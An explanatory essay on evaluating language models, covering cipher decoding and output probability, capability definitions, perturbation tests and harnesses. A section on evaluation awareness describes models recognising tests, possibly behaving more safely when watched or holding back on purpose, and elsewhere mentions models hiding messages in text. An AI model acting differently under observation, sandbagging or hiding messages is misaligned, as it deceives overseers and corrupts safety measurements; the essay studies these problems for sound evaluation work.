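Only one sentence encodes to a given message in rot-13. A perfect decoder would rule out every other sentence, however ordinary it was. GPT-4 decodes the cipher imperfectly, so similar sentences remain possible answers, and the more ordinary ones have an advantage. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 for "owl" over "own" based on the coded letters, but 1,000 to 1 for "own" based on ordinary English at that point in the sentence. The combined odds are then 100 to 1 for "own". McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to work out what a system trained on prediction is likely to do, but they do not claim that GPT-4 performs it internally.

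The argument also predicts which wrong answers GPT-4 will give. To test this, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences to a similar but implausible one. When decoding these, GPT-4 turned "a bridge of their owl" back into "a bridge of their own", "otters" into "others", and "beige responsibility" into "big responsibility". Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the plausible word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 was much worse at decoding a shift of 10 than rot-13, and its answers depended less on the message. They were on average 68 single-character edits from the correct text, compared with about 3 for rot-13, and one was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

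The same idea applies to other tasks. GPT-4 could put a reversed sentence back in order 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence, but only 53% of the time when it was not. It also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. For example, it sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. To check whether reverse order is just harder, McCoy and colleagues also tested numbers. In a large collection of web text, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers into ascending order with 82% accuracy and into descending order with 80%, which makes it much less likely that reversal itself caused the low accuracy with words.

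Shift ciphers are particularly good for separating such explanations. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out that the size of the shift determines how many steps decoding takes, while people's habits determine how often each shift appears online. The correct answer can also be any text, so an experimenter can vary its probability without changing the cipher.

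The rule "improbable answers are harder" takes one short sentence to write and applies to ciphers, reversed sentences, Pig Latin and several other tasks. Few people would write it down for a gain of 0.126 bits on a single cipher. But the rule's length stays the same however many tasks it covers, so the description-length formula favours it more when it applies to many tasks.

### Behaviours, capabilities and propensities

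McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others. They asked GPT-4 for answers directly, though they knew that prompts asking for intermediate steps can raise accuracy substantially. This is acceptable for comparing ordinary and shuffled sentences, provided that both come with the same prompt. Direct prompts would not be enough to show that GPT-4 cannot decode shuffled sentences, because a single prompt that worked reliably would refute that claim.

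A behaviour is what a model's outputs are like under given test conditions, while a capability is what the model can do reliably under some test conditions, which may be very different from the ones a researcher used. The 13% figure describes GPT-4's behaviour with a plain prompt, and the model's best performance on the same sentences might be much higher.

A propensity is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier research in which models that had to repeat a sentence containing a typo often corrected the typo. One experiment with one prompt cannot show whether this is a propensity, because that depends on whether the model could have copied the typo. If it copies the misspelled word when the prompt insists on an exact copy, then it has the ability, and the correction is a propensity under the plain prompt. If it corrects the word whatever the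 prompt, the evidence suggests a limitation instead.

Whether it matters more what a model tends to do or what it can do depends on who is asking. An archivist who wants exact transcriptions and types a plain request needs to know how often the model will silently "improve" the text. Its ability to copy perfectly under a better prompt doesn't help her until she finds that prompt. But someone who fears that criminals will use a model to write malicious software cannot rely on its tendency to refuse, since criminals will look for prompts that make it comply.

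### The same ciphers on reasoning models

GPT-4 answered the cipher questions without writing out any steps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to produce a chain of thought before answering. Such training rewards correct answers even when the text is improbable, so the effect of probability might have disappeared.

The effect of output probability on accuracy became smaller on some tasks but persisted. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable sentences correctly and 47% of the least probable. On a test with equal numbers of each, knowing which group a sentence belonged to would remove about 0.19 of the 0.89 bits of uncertainty about whether the model would decode it correctly. This is more than for GPT-4, so sentence probability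 predicted o1-preview's mistakes better, even though o1-preview was much more accurate.

The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had nearly vanished, but o1-preview was so close to 100% on many of them that little difference could show, so McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter "i", o1-preview again sorted them into alphabetical order substantially more accurately than into reverse order. They also counted the tokens in the model's hidden chain of thought, since OpenAI reported the number to users without showing the text. The model was 100% accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% accurate at forming them from the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second task. An evaluator who recorded only accuracy would have concluded that the two tasks were equally easy for the model.

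McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may favour probable text while it writes, as earlier models do, or it may favour lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers. They could not tell which because they could not read the chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose chain of thought is visible, provides a little evidence for the second. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), R1 found the right answer when decoding a cipher message, but its lengthy reasoning repeatedly questioned that answer because it "does not make sense in English". It then failed to encode a text with a shift of 3, although its intermediate steps were correct. These are single examples, so they do not show how often either behaviour occurs.

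McCoy and colleagues regard the o1 results as support for their approach. They argue that a model trained for both prediction and reasoning should be better at ciphers but still sensitive to probability, and o1 fitted that description. But this is a weaker test than the one in 2023, because almost any combination of better performance and remaining sensitivity would have fitted their explanation. Predicting the size of the remaining sensitivity would be a more demanding test.

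The o1-preview and R1 figures do not apply to 2026 models. A current model might decode all of these sentences correctly, in which case accuracy could not show whether the effect remained. To find out, the experimenter would need to use longer messages or a less familiar cipher, or count tokens.

### Why a fixed benchmark misses new behaviours

McCoy and colleagues knew what they were looking for, but researchers often don't. A benchmark is then little help, because they have to decide in advance what to put into the model and what to count in the output. For example, a test of grammar or general knowledge could not have revealed GPT-2's response to "TL;DR".

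Even a benchmark for summaries could have missed the interesting fact about GPT-2, that adding "TL;DR" to an article could make a general text predictor attempt a summary. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on news articles and scored the results by how many words and phrases they shared with summaries written by people. With "TL;DR", GPT-2 scored 21.4, barely above the 21.0 scored by three sentences picked at random from the article. Someone comparing summarising programs would have rejected it. But without "TL;DR" its score fell to 15.0, and the effect of the prompt appears only when these two conditions are compared.

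The scoring rule can also hide a behaviour or even reward it. Holtzman and colleagues cite research on photo-captioning programs that sometimes mentioned objects not in the picture. The standard metrics rewarded these errors because the invented objects made the captions sound more like the reference captions.

Benchmarks are useful for suggesting where to look for a behaviour. If a model translates news well and medical leaflets badly, something about its behaviour differs between the two. Someone then has to read the translations to find out whether the model omits sentences, gets the terms wrong or writes about something else.

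### Searching without a list

Reading outputs is still a productive way to find behaviours. Holtzman and colleagues argue that a lifetime surrounded by human language makes people good at noticing text that is almost right. It also skews what they find towards strange mistakes, which catch a reader's attention more easily than consistent, unremarkable habits. As a result, most of the behaviours that have a name are failures, such as endless repetition.

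The training data can suggest what to look for. Holtzman and colleagues distinguish four cases:

- A pattern may occur in both the training data and the outputs, as with "TL;DR".
- It may occur only in the outputs. Many large translation models, for example, sometimes return an empty translation.
- It may occur only in the training data. Long human stories keep their characters and events consistent, but in 2023 models could not yet do this over very long texts.
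- A pattern in the data may lead to a different pattern in the outputs, which is the hardest case to find.

Their example of the last case shows how hard it can be to confirm a discovery. Two researchers reported in 2022 that DALL·E 2, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from text, had a "hidden vocabulary" of nonsense words that reliably produced certain kinds of image. Others disputed this. But a critic who shows that one nonsense word does not always produce birds, for instance, refutes only that entry and not the general claim, since the vocabulary might contain other words. To make the claim testable, the researchers would have to specify which words have this effect, in which prompts and how often.

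Once researchers have found a behaviour, they can use it to generate new tests. Holtzman and colleagues imagine a model that can hide messages in its text while it does something else. People would want to know whether the model can do this in poems, computer programs and any other task, which a single benchmark for hidden messages would not show. Holtzman and colleagues therefore combine the behaviour with existing tasks. In one example, the model has to hide the word "pooch" in a limerick, and in another it has to hide the word in a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers. They had GPT-4 write the examples, but they needed to select and edit its work considerably.

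Other researchers have tried to automate the whole search. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) uses one model as a scientist and another, or the same one, as its subject. In each round, the scientist receives a sample of earlier discoveries and proposes a new kind of task, which the subject attempts. A filter keeps the task if it is "interestingly new". With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, the program kept 1,330 tasks from 5,000 rounds. They fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and the interpretation of laws.

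No person could have written and tried so many kinds of task as quickly. But a success or failure on one of the 1,330 tasks is only an observation, because a behaviour requires a rule that holds for new inputs. Using GPT-4o in both roles also means that any kind of task it would never generate will be missing from the results, however good or bad it is at that task. Where the model also judges the answers, it may fail to detect its own mistakes.

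The safest check is one that does not depend on the model. For a cipher, a few lines of code can supply the right answer. For a legal argument, a lawyer has to mark a sample of the answers and compare her marks with the automatic ones. Testing many tasks also produces false alarms. If a researcher tests each of the 1,330 tasks for a surprising pattern and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, she should expect about 66 surprises even if there is nothing to find. She can treat each surprise as a hypothesis, write down what it predicts, and test the prediction on new items.

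### When the input gives the test away

All these methods assume that a model treats a test the same way as an ordinary request. Holtzman and colleagues counted this among the great advantages of studying generative models, both in 2023 and in their 2025 journal version. Experiments on people and animals suffer from observer effects. The horse Clever Hans, for example, seemed to answer questions but was reacting to the people watching him. A language model reacts only to its input. If two researchers send the same text to the same weights, each possible output has the same probability for both, whatever they hope to see.

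This is true of identical inputs, but tests are rarely identical to ordinary requests. They tend to be tidier and have a clear right answer, and some place the model in an implausible moral dilemma. Holtzman and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem, warning that test items may contain "tells", traces of style or content that reveal more than the experimenter intended. Later evidence suggests that such tells are common and that models can use them.

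Researchers say a model shows evaluation awareness when its outputs or internal states distinguish tests from ordinary use. The term need not imply consciousness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews some early cases. In 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, while searching for information in a text, commented unprompted that it might be in a test. Another group found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of alignment, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, and could often identify their exact purpose.

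Larger models seem to be better at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared models from several families, including versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and found that this ability grew with size according to a power law. If the trend continues, the problem will be worst for the largest models, which are the ones people most want to test.

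*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on each of six models. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. At the best layer of every model, the probe scored above 0.7. All six models therefore contain information that helps separate the two kinds of prompt, but this does not show that they use it. A probe might also succeed by detecting formal language or exam-style layout, which a model has to represent anyway to answer properly.

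Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported evaluation awareness in their own models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that these reports use different metrics. Some metrics measure what a model represents internally and others measure what it writes or does, so a higher figure for one company's model does not show that it recognises more tests than another's. In September 2026, researchers released *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark that measures how well frontier models recognise tests.

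The effect on a test result can be large. Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of the items as tests. It acts safely on a proportion $a$ of those and on a proportion $b$ of the rest. The measured safety rate is

$$m = qa + (1-q)b.$$

If the measured rate is 95%, and the model acts safely on every item it recognises, then

$$b = \frac{0.95 - q}{1 - q}.$$

If it recognises none of the items, $b$ is 95%. If it recognises half of them, $b$ is 90%, and if it recognises nine out of ten, $b$ is only 50%. The same score could therefore mean a failure rate of 5% or 50% on requests that do not look like tests. The numbers are invented, and a real model might act no differently when it recognises a test. But an evaluator who knows neither $q$ nor $a$ cannot tell from the score whether the model acts differently.

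This affects claims about propensities most, because they are about what the model will do outside the test. It affects a claim that a model can decode a cipher less, because recognising the question as a test does not supply the answer. A model that decodes fifty new messages correctly has shown that it can do so under those conditions. Failure is harder to interpret, since a model might hold back if it recognised that a high score would have unwelcome consequences.

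Evaluators can make test items more realistic, for example by basing them on real conversations, though they can remove only the signs of a test that they know about. They can also study the effect of these signs directly by writing two versions of a request, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the outputs. If the outputs differ consistently, the evaluators have found a behaviour in the formal sense, which is a rule that predicts a feature of the output from a cue in the input. Language models are well suited to this experiment because their stored weights are the same on the second run, whereas a person who sits an exam twice remembers the first time.

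## What it means to say that a model can do something

One attempt at decoding a message doesn't show whether a model can do it, because a correct answer may be luck and a wrong one may mean only that the model needed a different prompt. A claim about what a model can do has to cover more than the outputs anyone has seen, and researchers don't agree on how to make that generalisation. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, found no established definition of "capability". In practice, researchers credit a model with an ability if it does well on tasks that seem to require it. Sceptics then look for surprising failures, or for quirks in the questions that made success easy, and there is no agreed rule for settling the dispute.

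Harding and Sharadin propose a definition that has since found some use, for example in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). They arrive at it by repairing an obviously bad rule.

### Repairing a bad rule

A bad rule for deciding whether a model has an ability is to ask it one question under one set of test conditions, then conclude that it has the ability if the answer is right and lacks it if the answer is wrong. Harding and Sharadin apply this rule to Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If we hand him one forged vase and he says "forgery", the rule has us call him an expert, even though he could have chosen his answer by tossing a coin.

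Their counterpart among language models is UNIFORM, an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with all tokens equally likely. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, UNIFORM will begin its answer to "What is 23 + 34?" with "57" about once in 100,000 attempts. Under the bad rule, that one success would show that UNIFORM can add. An ability therefore requires reliable success over many questions, and how reliable depends on the ability. A calculator that is right half the time is useless, but a company may worry about a model that produces hate speech once in a thousand conversations.

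Asking many questions under one set of conditions is still not enough, because Kevin may know about vases but fail in a dark room. Since Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists and psychologists have distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how much of that ability someone shows on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstands the wording. Similarly, a base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

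A model's score can depend on strange conditions, such as how many times the prompt repeats the question. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models without a chain of thought and, in some runs, repeated the question in the prompt. On a set of causal reasoning problems, fifty repeats raised the normalised score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 24% to 44%, while three repeats made no clear difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed no clear change with any number of repeats. Repeating a question adds no information about the problem, so the lower score must have understated what Opus 4.6 could do.

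A model may also fail a task because it got an earlier step wrong. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) divided ten picture and video tasks into steps and gave them to 12 leading models. In one task, the order of events depended on where the camera was, so a model could reason well about time and still fail by misjudging the camera's position. Giving models the right answer to one earlier step raised accuracy on this task from 27% to 65%. Giving them all the earlier answers raised average accuracy from 41% to 72% on tasks that mainly required reasoning, but left about three quarters of the errors on spatial and temporal tasks.

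This suggests that many apparent reasoning errors began as perception errors. But supplying wrong answers to the earlier steps also improved the reasoning scores of 10 of the 12 models, so part of the gain probably came from having the problem laid out in steps, whether or not those answers were correct.

Such cases support what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, which they think most practitioners take for granted. On this analysis, a model can do a task if there are some test conditions under which it does the task reliably. Kevin's failure in the dark room no longer counts against him if he succeeds in daylight.

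However, the orthodox analysis is too permissive. Test conditions include the prompting strategy, which can be any rule that turns a question into a prompt. Suppose the rule is to compute each sum and put the answer in the prompt, as in "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A program that can only copy numbers would then get every sum right, and would count as able to add under the orthodox analysis.

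Harding and Sharadin use the "output 57" prompt to show that a right answer can be a coincidence. Kevin could also be right by coincidence if he had memorised the labels of these particular vases, or if he were picking out the battered ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be battered. They cite a real case in which GPT-4 did well on a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs but turned out to have memorised most of them.

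Their own definition adds a condition to exclude such cases. A model can do a task if there are test conditions under which the following holds reliably: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, the model succeeds. The difference from the orthodox analysis is easiest to see in terms of probabilities. Let $S$ mean that the model succeeds, $D$ that its output is directed at the task, $B$ the test conditions and $r$ the reliability we demand. Then the two definitions require, for some $B$,

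$$\text{orthodox: } P(S \mid B) \ge r, \qquad \text{conditional: } P(S \mid D, B) \ge r.$$

Harding and Sharadin call $D$ "trying" for short, but they do not claim that a model has intentions.

### Changing the question to test the answer

One proposed way to find out whether an output is directed at a task is a behavioural test. A good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been different, so the evaluator changes the input and checks whether the output behaves as the explanation predicts. The output should change if the difference in the input matters to the task and stay the same otherwise.

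| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 57 becomes 58 | Still 57 | Adding |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" | Still 57 | Still 57 | Copying |
| The same, but asking for a random number between 50 and 60 | Probably changes | Probably changes | Choosing at random |

The evaluator has to choose changes that test for the rival explanation they have in mind. Consider a program that reads every plus sign as a multiplication sign. It answers 782 to 23 + 34, gives a different number for 24 + 34, and gives the same answer when a question is reworded, so it would pass both parts of the test in the table. Asking for 24 + 33 exposes it, because the sum is still 57 but the program's answer changes to 792. The evaluator should also use greedy decoding or repeat each prompt several times, since random sampling can change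 an answer even when the prompt stays the same.

Harding and Sharadin build the test into a protocol for evaluating a model:

1. Decide what counts as success, and generate many questions.
2. Choose several sets of test conditions, and run every question under each of them.
3. Apply a perturbation test, fixed in advance, to every output. Discard the outputs that are not directed at the task.
4. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, it can do the task.

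Failure under every set that the evaluator tried is harder to interpret, because there may be others.

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 sums under one set of conditions. Of the model's answers, 120 pass the perturbation test, and 114 of these are right. The other 80 fail the test, though ten of them are right by luck. The raw accuracy and the conditional figure are then

$$\frac{114 + 10}{200} = 62\%, \qquad \frac{114}{120} = 95\%.$$

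If we require 90% reliability, these results support the claim that the model can add under the conditional definition but not under the orthodox one.

The 80 rejected answers should make us less confident in the 95% figure. Rejecting them shrinks the sample, though that is the smaller problem. With 120 answers, the usual confidence interval runs from about 90% to 98%. If only 20 answers had passed and 19 were right, the figure would still be 95%, but the interval would run from about 76% to 99%.

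More seriously, the 120 are not a random selection from the 200. If most of the 80 rejected sums require carrying a digit, the evaluator has learned only that the model can add without carrying. The results alone do not rule this out. If the model had attempted those 80, it might have got none or all of them right, so its accuracy on the full set could lie anywhere between 57% and 97%.

The test may also discard honest mistakes. A pupil who is unsure of 47 + 38 may answer 75 to one wording of the question and 95 to another. She is trying to add both times, but because her answer changes with the wording, the test would reject it and keep the sums she knows. Her conditional score would then overstate her ability. The evaluator should therefore read the 80 rejected answers. If they are refusals or off-topic remarks, 95% is a fair estimate of the model's accuracy when it adds. If they are numbers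 close to the right sum, they look like failed attempts, and 62% is the fairer figure.

Someone using the model as a calculator under these conditions should expect 62% either way. Harding and Sharadin accept that people often need to know both how often a model attempts a task and how well it does when it tries.

### Shortcuts and altered rules

Researchers were running experiments of this kind before there was a definition to justify them. Some used natural language inference, the task in the SNLI dataset of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program could get this right by understanding the sentences, or by noticing that every important word in the second also occurs in the first. Swapping "judge" and "actor" in the first sentence shows which method the program uses, because the second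 sentence no longer follows, but a program that only matches words would still judge that it does.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had reason to suspect that models would learn the shortcut. In MNLI, a widely used training set, 2,158 examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it. They used templates to create 30,000 new pairs that tested this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The shortcut gave the wrong answer for half of the pairs. They tested BERT and three other programs, all of which scored well on MNLI's test questions. On the pairs where the shortcuts failed, the programs' accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

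A score so far below chance is informative because a program that guessed would have been right about half the time. BERT scored 0% when the pair differed only in who did what to whom. But it scored 39% on some other pairs and 49% on sentences beginning with "if", so the shortcuts don't fully describe its behavior. Adding similar pairs to the training data reduced the failures. The experiment therefore showed what BERT had learned from MNLI, not what a program of its design could learn.

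In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a basic assumption of each. In one, the model had to add in base 9, where the digits stop at 8, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. Another used an invented version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. A third swapped the knights and bishops in the starting position of chess.

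A model could fail such a task because it did not understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each task an additional easy question that only someone who understood the rule would answer correctly. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one, such as 20 after 18.

GPT-4 and three other models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures that worked only under the usual rules. These results bear on how general the models' abilities are. A bookkeeper who adds perfectly in base 10 but makes mistakes in base 9 can still do her job, and Harding and Sharadin would test her only with changes that might come up in that job. But GPT-4's correct sums in base 10 were not enough to show a general grasp of addition.

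These results concern models from 2023. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar drop in two small models trained with reinforcement learning. When problems contained a rule that contradicted known facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-weight model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-weight model. Leading models are far larger, so these figures are weak evidence about them.

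The best-known experiment of this type is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024), which turned 100 school mathematics word problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The paper tested 25 models and reported lower scores on the new versions, with larger drops when the numbers changed than when the names did. For some models, such as GPT-4o, the drop was negligible.

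Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses to math problems that sound relevant but are not. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses reduced one small model's accuracy by over 65%, and o1-preview's also fell significantly. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem beforehand did not generally fix this. The researchers took these results as evidence that the models matched patterns from their training data and could not reason logically.

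Later work weakened the part of this argument that rests on changed numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original models, leaving out OpenAI's. A model's answers to the 50 versions of one problem tend to be right or wrong together, so 5,000 answers contain much less information than 5,000 unrelated answers would. Once they allowed for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried.

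They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. The experimenters had therefore changed two things at once in the perturbation test. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect poor calculation instead of poor reasoning.

A non-significant result does not prove that there was no drop, especially when the comparison rests on only 100 original problems. The retest also left out the problems with irrelevant clauses, and the results on those remain the stronger evidence that the models of 2024 were doing something other than working out what the problem said. Because the retest used the old models, it corrects the account of how they performed but does not show how a 2026 model would do on the kiwi problem.

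### Other definitions of a capability

*Foundational Challenges* describes other ways to define a capability. One of them drops all talk of trying. Write $f$ for the model, $g$ for a function that does the task perfectly, such as addition, and $A$ for a set of inputs. The model has the capability over that domain if

$$f|_A \approx g,$$

which means that its outputs approximately match those of $g$ for every input in $A$. This resembles a benchmark score, except that the claim covers all of $A$, including questions nobody has asked. Its great merit is that it forces the speaker to specify $A$. "It can add integers of up to three digits" is much easier to check than "it can add".

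Another definition is that a model can do something if it contains a circuit, a part of the network that carries out the computation. By this definition, a model with a circuit for addition can add, even if that circuit rarely affects its answers. This would suit a regulator who fears that someone will retrain a model to bring out a dangerous ability. But researchers would have to find the circuit first, which is still difficult in large models. The survey also mentions treating capabilities as the statistical factors that explain why some models do better than others, an idea that leads to ability profiles.

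Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, put the evaluator into the definition. They start from an idea in cryptography. A coin toss is random enough for someone who watches it with the naked eye, but not for someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict the result. They think that a claim about a model's abilities should similarly specify whom the model could fool. An evaluator $e$ questions either the model $g$ or a perfect performer $\mu$ and then accepts or rejects it. Her power to tell them apart is

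$$\text{dist}_e(g,\mu) = \big|\Pr[e \text{ accepts } g] - \Pr[e \text{ accepts } \mu]\big|.$$

Suppose a program adds correctly 95% of the time, and an evaluator accepts it only if every answer is right. The evaluator will reject the program with probability 0.05 after one random sum, $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 0.40, after ten, and about 0.99 after a hundred. Whether the same program appears able to add therefore depends on how many sums the evaluator checks. Murty and colleagues conclude that developers who put more resources into a model should put more into evaluating it. BERT, for example, looked competent to anyone who had only MNLI's test questions.

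Two imaginary cases show where the definitions differ. In the first, a program adds two two-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a stored table of all 8,100 sums. In the second, a model contains a working circuit for addition, but the circuit never affects its output, and the model answers every addition problem with a poem.

| Definition | Complete table of two-digit sums | Unused circuit |
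|---|---|---|
| Agreement over a domain | Can add two-digit numbers, and no others | Cannot add |
| Circuit | Depends on whether a stored table counts as a circuit for addition | Can add |
| Indistinguishable to an evaluator | Can add, if she asks only two-digit sums | Cannot add, if she asks any sum |
| Conditional | Can add two-digit numbers | No attempts from which to judge |

Harding and Sharadin accept that a complete lookup table would count as having an ability. They think that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, it would be fair to say that he could spot forgeries. Memorisation undermines an ability claim only if there are cases it doesn't cover. If Kevin had memorised only some vases, an auctioneer who sold only those could safely employ him, but he would be no help with a new one.

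### Model, harness and product

So far, the claims have been about the model, but people rarely use a model on its own. Suppose a company adds a content filter that blocks every piece of hate speech its model writes. Harding and Sharadin would say that the model can still write hate speech, even though the product cannot. What a user can do with a model is a separate question, because an inexperienced programmer might be able to make malware with help from a model that could not make it alone.

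Some abilities are hard to test in the model alone. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) examines chatbots that search a collection of documents and answer from what they find. If the search returns the wrong document, even an excellent model will answer badly. Evaluators can compare models by giving them all the same search results, but the score still describes a model together with a search system.

In a hypothetical benchmark of puzzle games, software called a harness connects a model to the games. A new model solves 60% of the games with a standard harness used for every company's models. It solves 98% with a second harness, which uses the developer's own features for managing the text available to the model. The developer announces that its model has mastered the games, and a critic replies that the higher score came from the harness.

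The critic goes too far, since a harness without a model would solve nothing. Both the orthodox and the conditional definition require only one suitable set of test conditions, so the 98% is the relevant evidence for whether the model can solve these games. The 98% would not count if the harness supplied the solutions, as the "output 57" prompt does, but managing the model's text seems more like turning on the lights for Kevin than whispering the answers to him.

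One way to check what a scaffold contributes is to give it to a weaker model. *CounterBench* (2025) did this with questions about what would have happened if some event had been different. Its scaffold is a procedure that leads a model through steps and lets it go back to correct them. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 91.8% with this procedure and 49.3% with another one. GPT-3.5 rose only from 49.6% to 58.9%, and an older GPT-3 model did not improve. DeepSeek-V3's high score depended on both the model and the procedure, so dividing the 42-point gain between them would make little sense.

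Comparing models is a different matter. Giving every model the same harness seems fair. Harding and Sharadin disagree with this practice, because the same conditions can hamper one model more than another. They would find the best conditions for each model, excluding those in which the prompt gives the answer away. The repeated questions in *Think Fast* show how much depends on this choice:

| Normalised score on causal reasoning | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
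|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 31% | 24% |
| Fifty repeats | 22% | 44% |
| Best result for each model | 42% (two repeats) | 44% (fifty repeats) |

When both models are tested under the same conditions, either can score much higher than the other, depending on which conditions are chosen. When each is tested under the conditions that suit it best, their scores are nearly equal, though picking the highest of several noisy scores makes both look slightly better than they are.

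Testing each model under its own conditions also creates a problem, because a company that spends more on finding the right harness will get a higher score, and an outsider may be unable to tell how much of the advantage comes from the model. In the imaginary case, a customer who will run the model in the standard harness should use the 60% score. If a customer's copy always comes with the developer's features, those features are in effect part of the model, and the higher score is the better guide, at least for tasks like these.

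### Problems with "trying"

The conditional definition depends on finding the best explanation of an output, and behaviour may not be enough to identify it. Some abilities would produce the same outputs under all test conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that understanding a sentence and being sensitive to which words occur together might be two such abilities. If so, no perturbation could distinguish them, and researchers would have to study the model's internal computation. The problem is worse for models than for people, because when a child solves an addition problem in several wordings, we assume that her mind works roughly like ours, but we can't assume this about a neural network.

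Some tasks may leave the evaluator no irrelevant change to make. A translator has to respond to every difference in meaning or tone, so almost any change to the sentence is relevant. The evaluator can still reword the instruction, for instance from "translate this" to "put this into French", but that doesn't show whether the model is following the meaning of the sentence. Writing a poem raises a related difficulty, since a good poet asked twice for a poem about the sea will write two different poems. The evaluator could require only that certain features stay the same, such as the subject and the rhyme scheme, but evaluators may disagree about which features matter.

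A last difficulty is deciding whether a model can do something it never tries to do. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually leaves the ability intact and makes attempts rarer, which is why an unusual prompt can still get the model to comply. But if training worked so well that no prompt could make the model attempt to write hate speech, most people would say it had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

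Harding and Sharadin add a condition borrowed from the philosophy of human action. For a model to be able to do a task, there must be an action it could practically take that would get the task done. They measure how practical an action is by the probability that the model will produce a text that carries it out. If that probability is negligible under every prompt, the model lacks the ability, even if it would have done the task well had it tried.

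## What it means to say that a model cannot do something

Nobody can try every prompt, so a claim that no prompt would work always goes beyond the evidence. On the conditional definition, "cannot" means that a model's attempts are too unreliable under every set of test conditions:

$$P(S \mid D, B) < r \text{ for every } B.$$

One well-controlled experiment can support the claim that a model can do something, because the model only has to succeed under one suitable set of conditions. If a model decodes 200 out of 200 new messages, and the evaluator has ruled out memorised answers and hints in the prompt, failures with other prompts will not overturn the result. Two hundred failures would be much weaker evidence that the model cannot decode the messages, because a colleague might find a working prompt the next day. Someone who claims that a model cannot do something has to give a reason to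 expect failure under conditions that nobody has tried.

People still need claims about what a model cannot do. A hospital has to decide which jobs to keep away from a model, and a regulator may have to decide whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon. A narrower claim that states the conditions and the degree of reliability is often enough. For example, an evaluator could establish in an afternoon that a model decodes fewer than one message in five with a plain prompt and no tools.

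### Five findings reported as "cannot"

Researchers use the word for at least five different findings, and each needs its own evidence.

| Finding | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is absent | A model knows nothing of a language that was missing from its training data | Failure under many different conditions, preferably with an explanation of why the ability would be missing |
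| The ability is partial | A model adds numbers of up to six digits but no longer ones | Results at each level of difficulty |
| The ability is unreliable | A model gets the same sum right on seven attempts out of ten | Repeated attempts at the same items |
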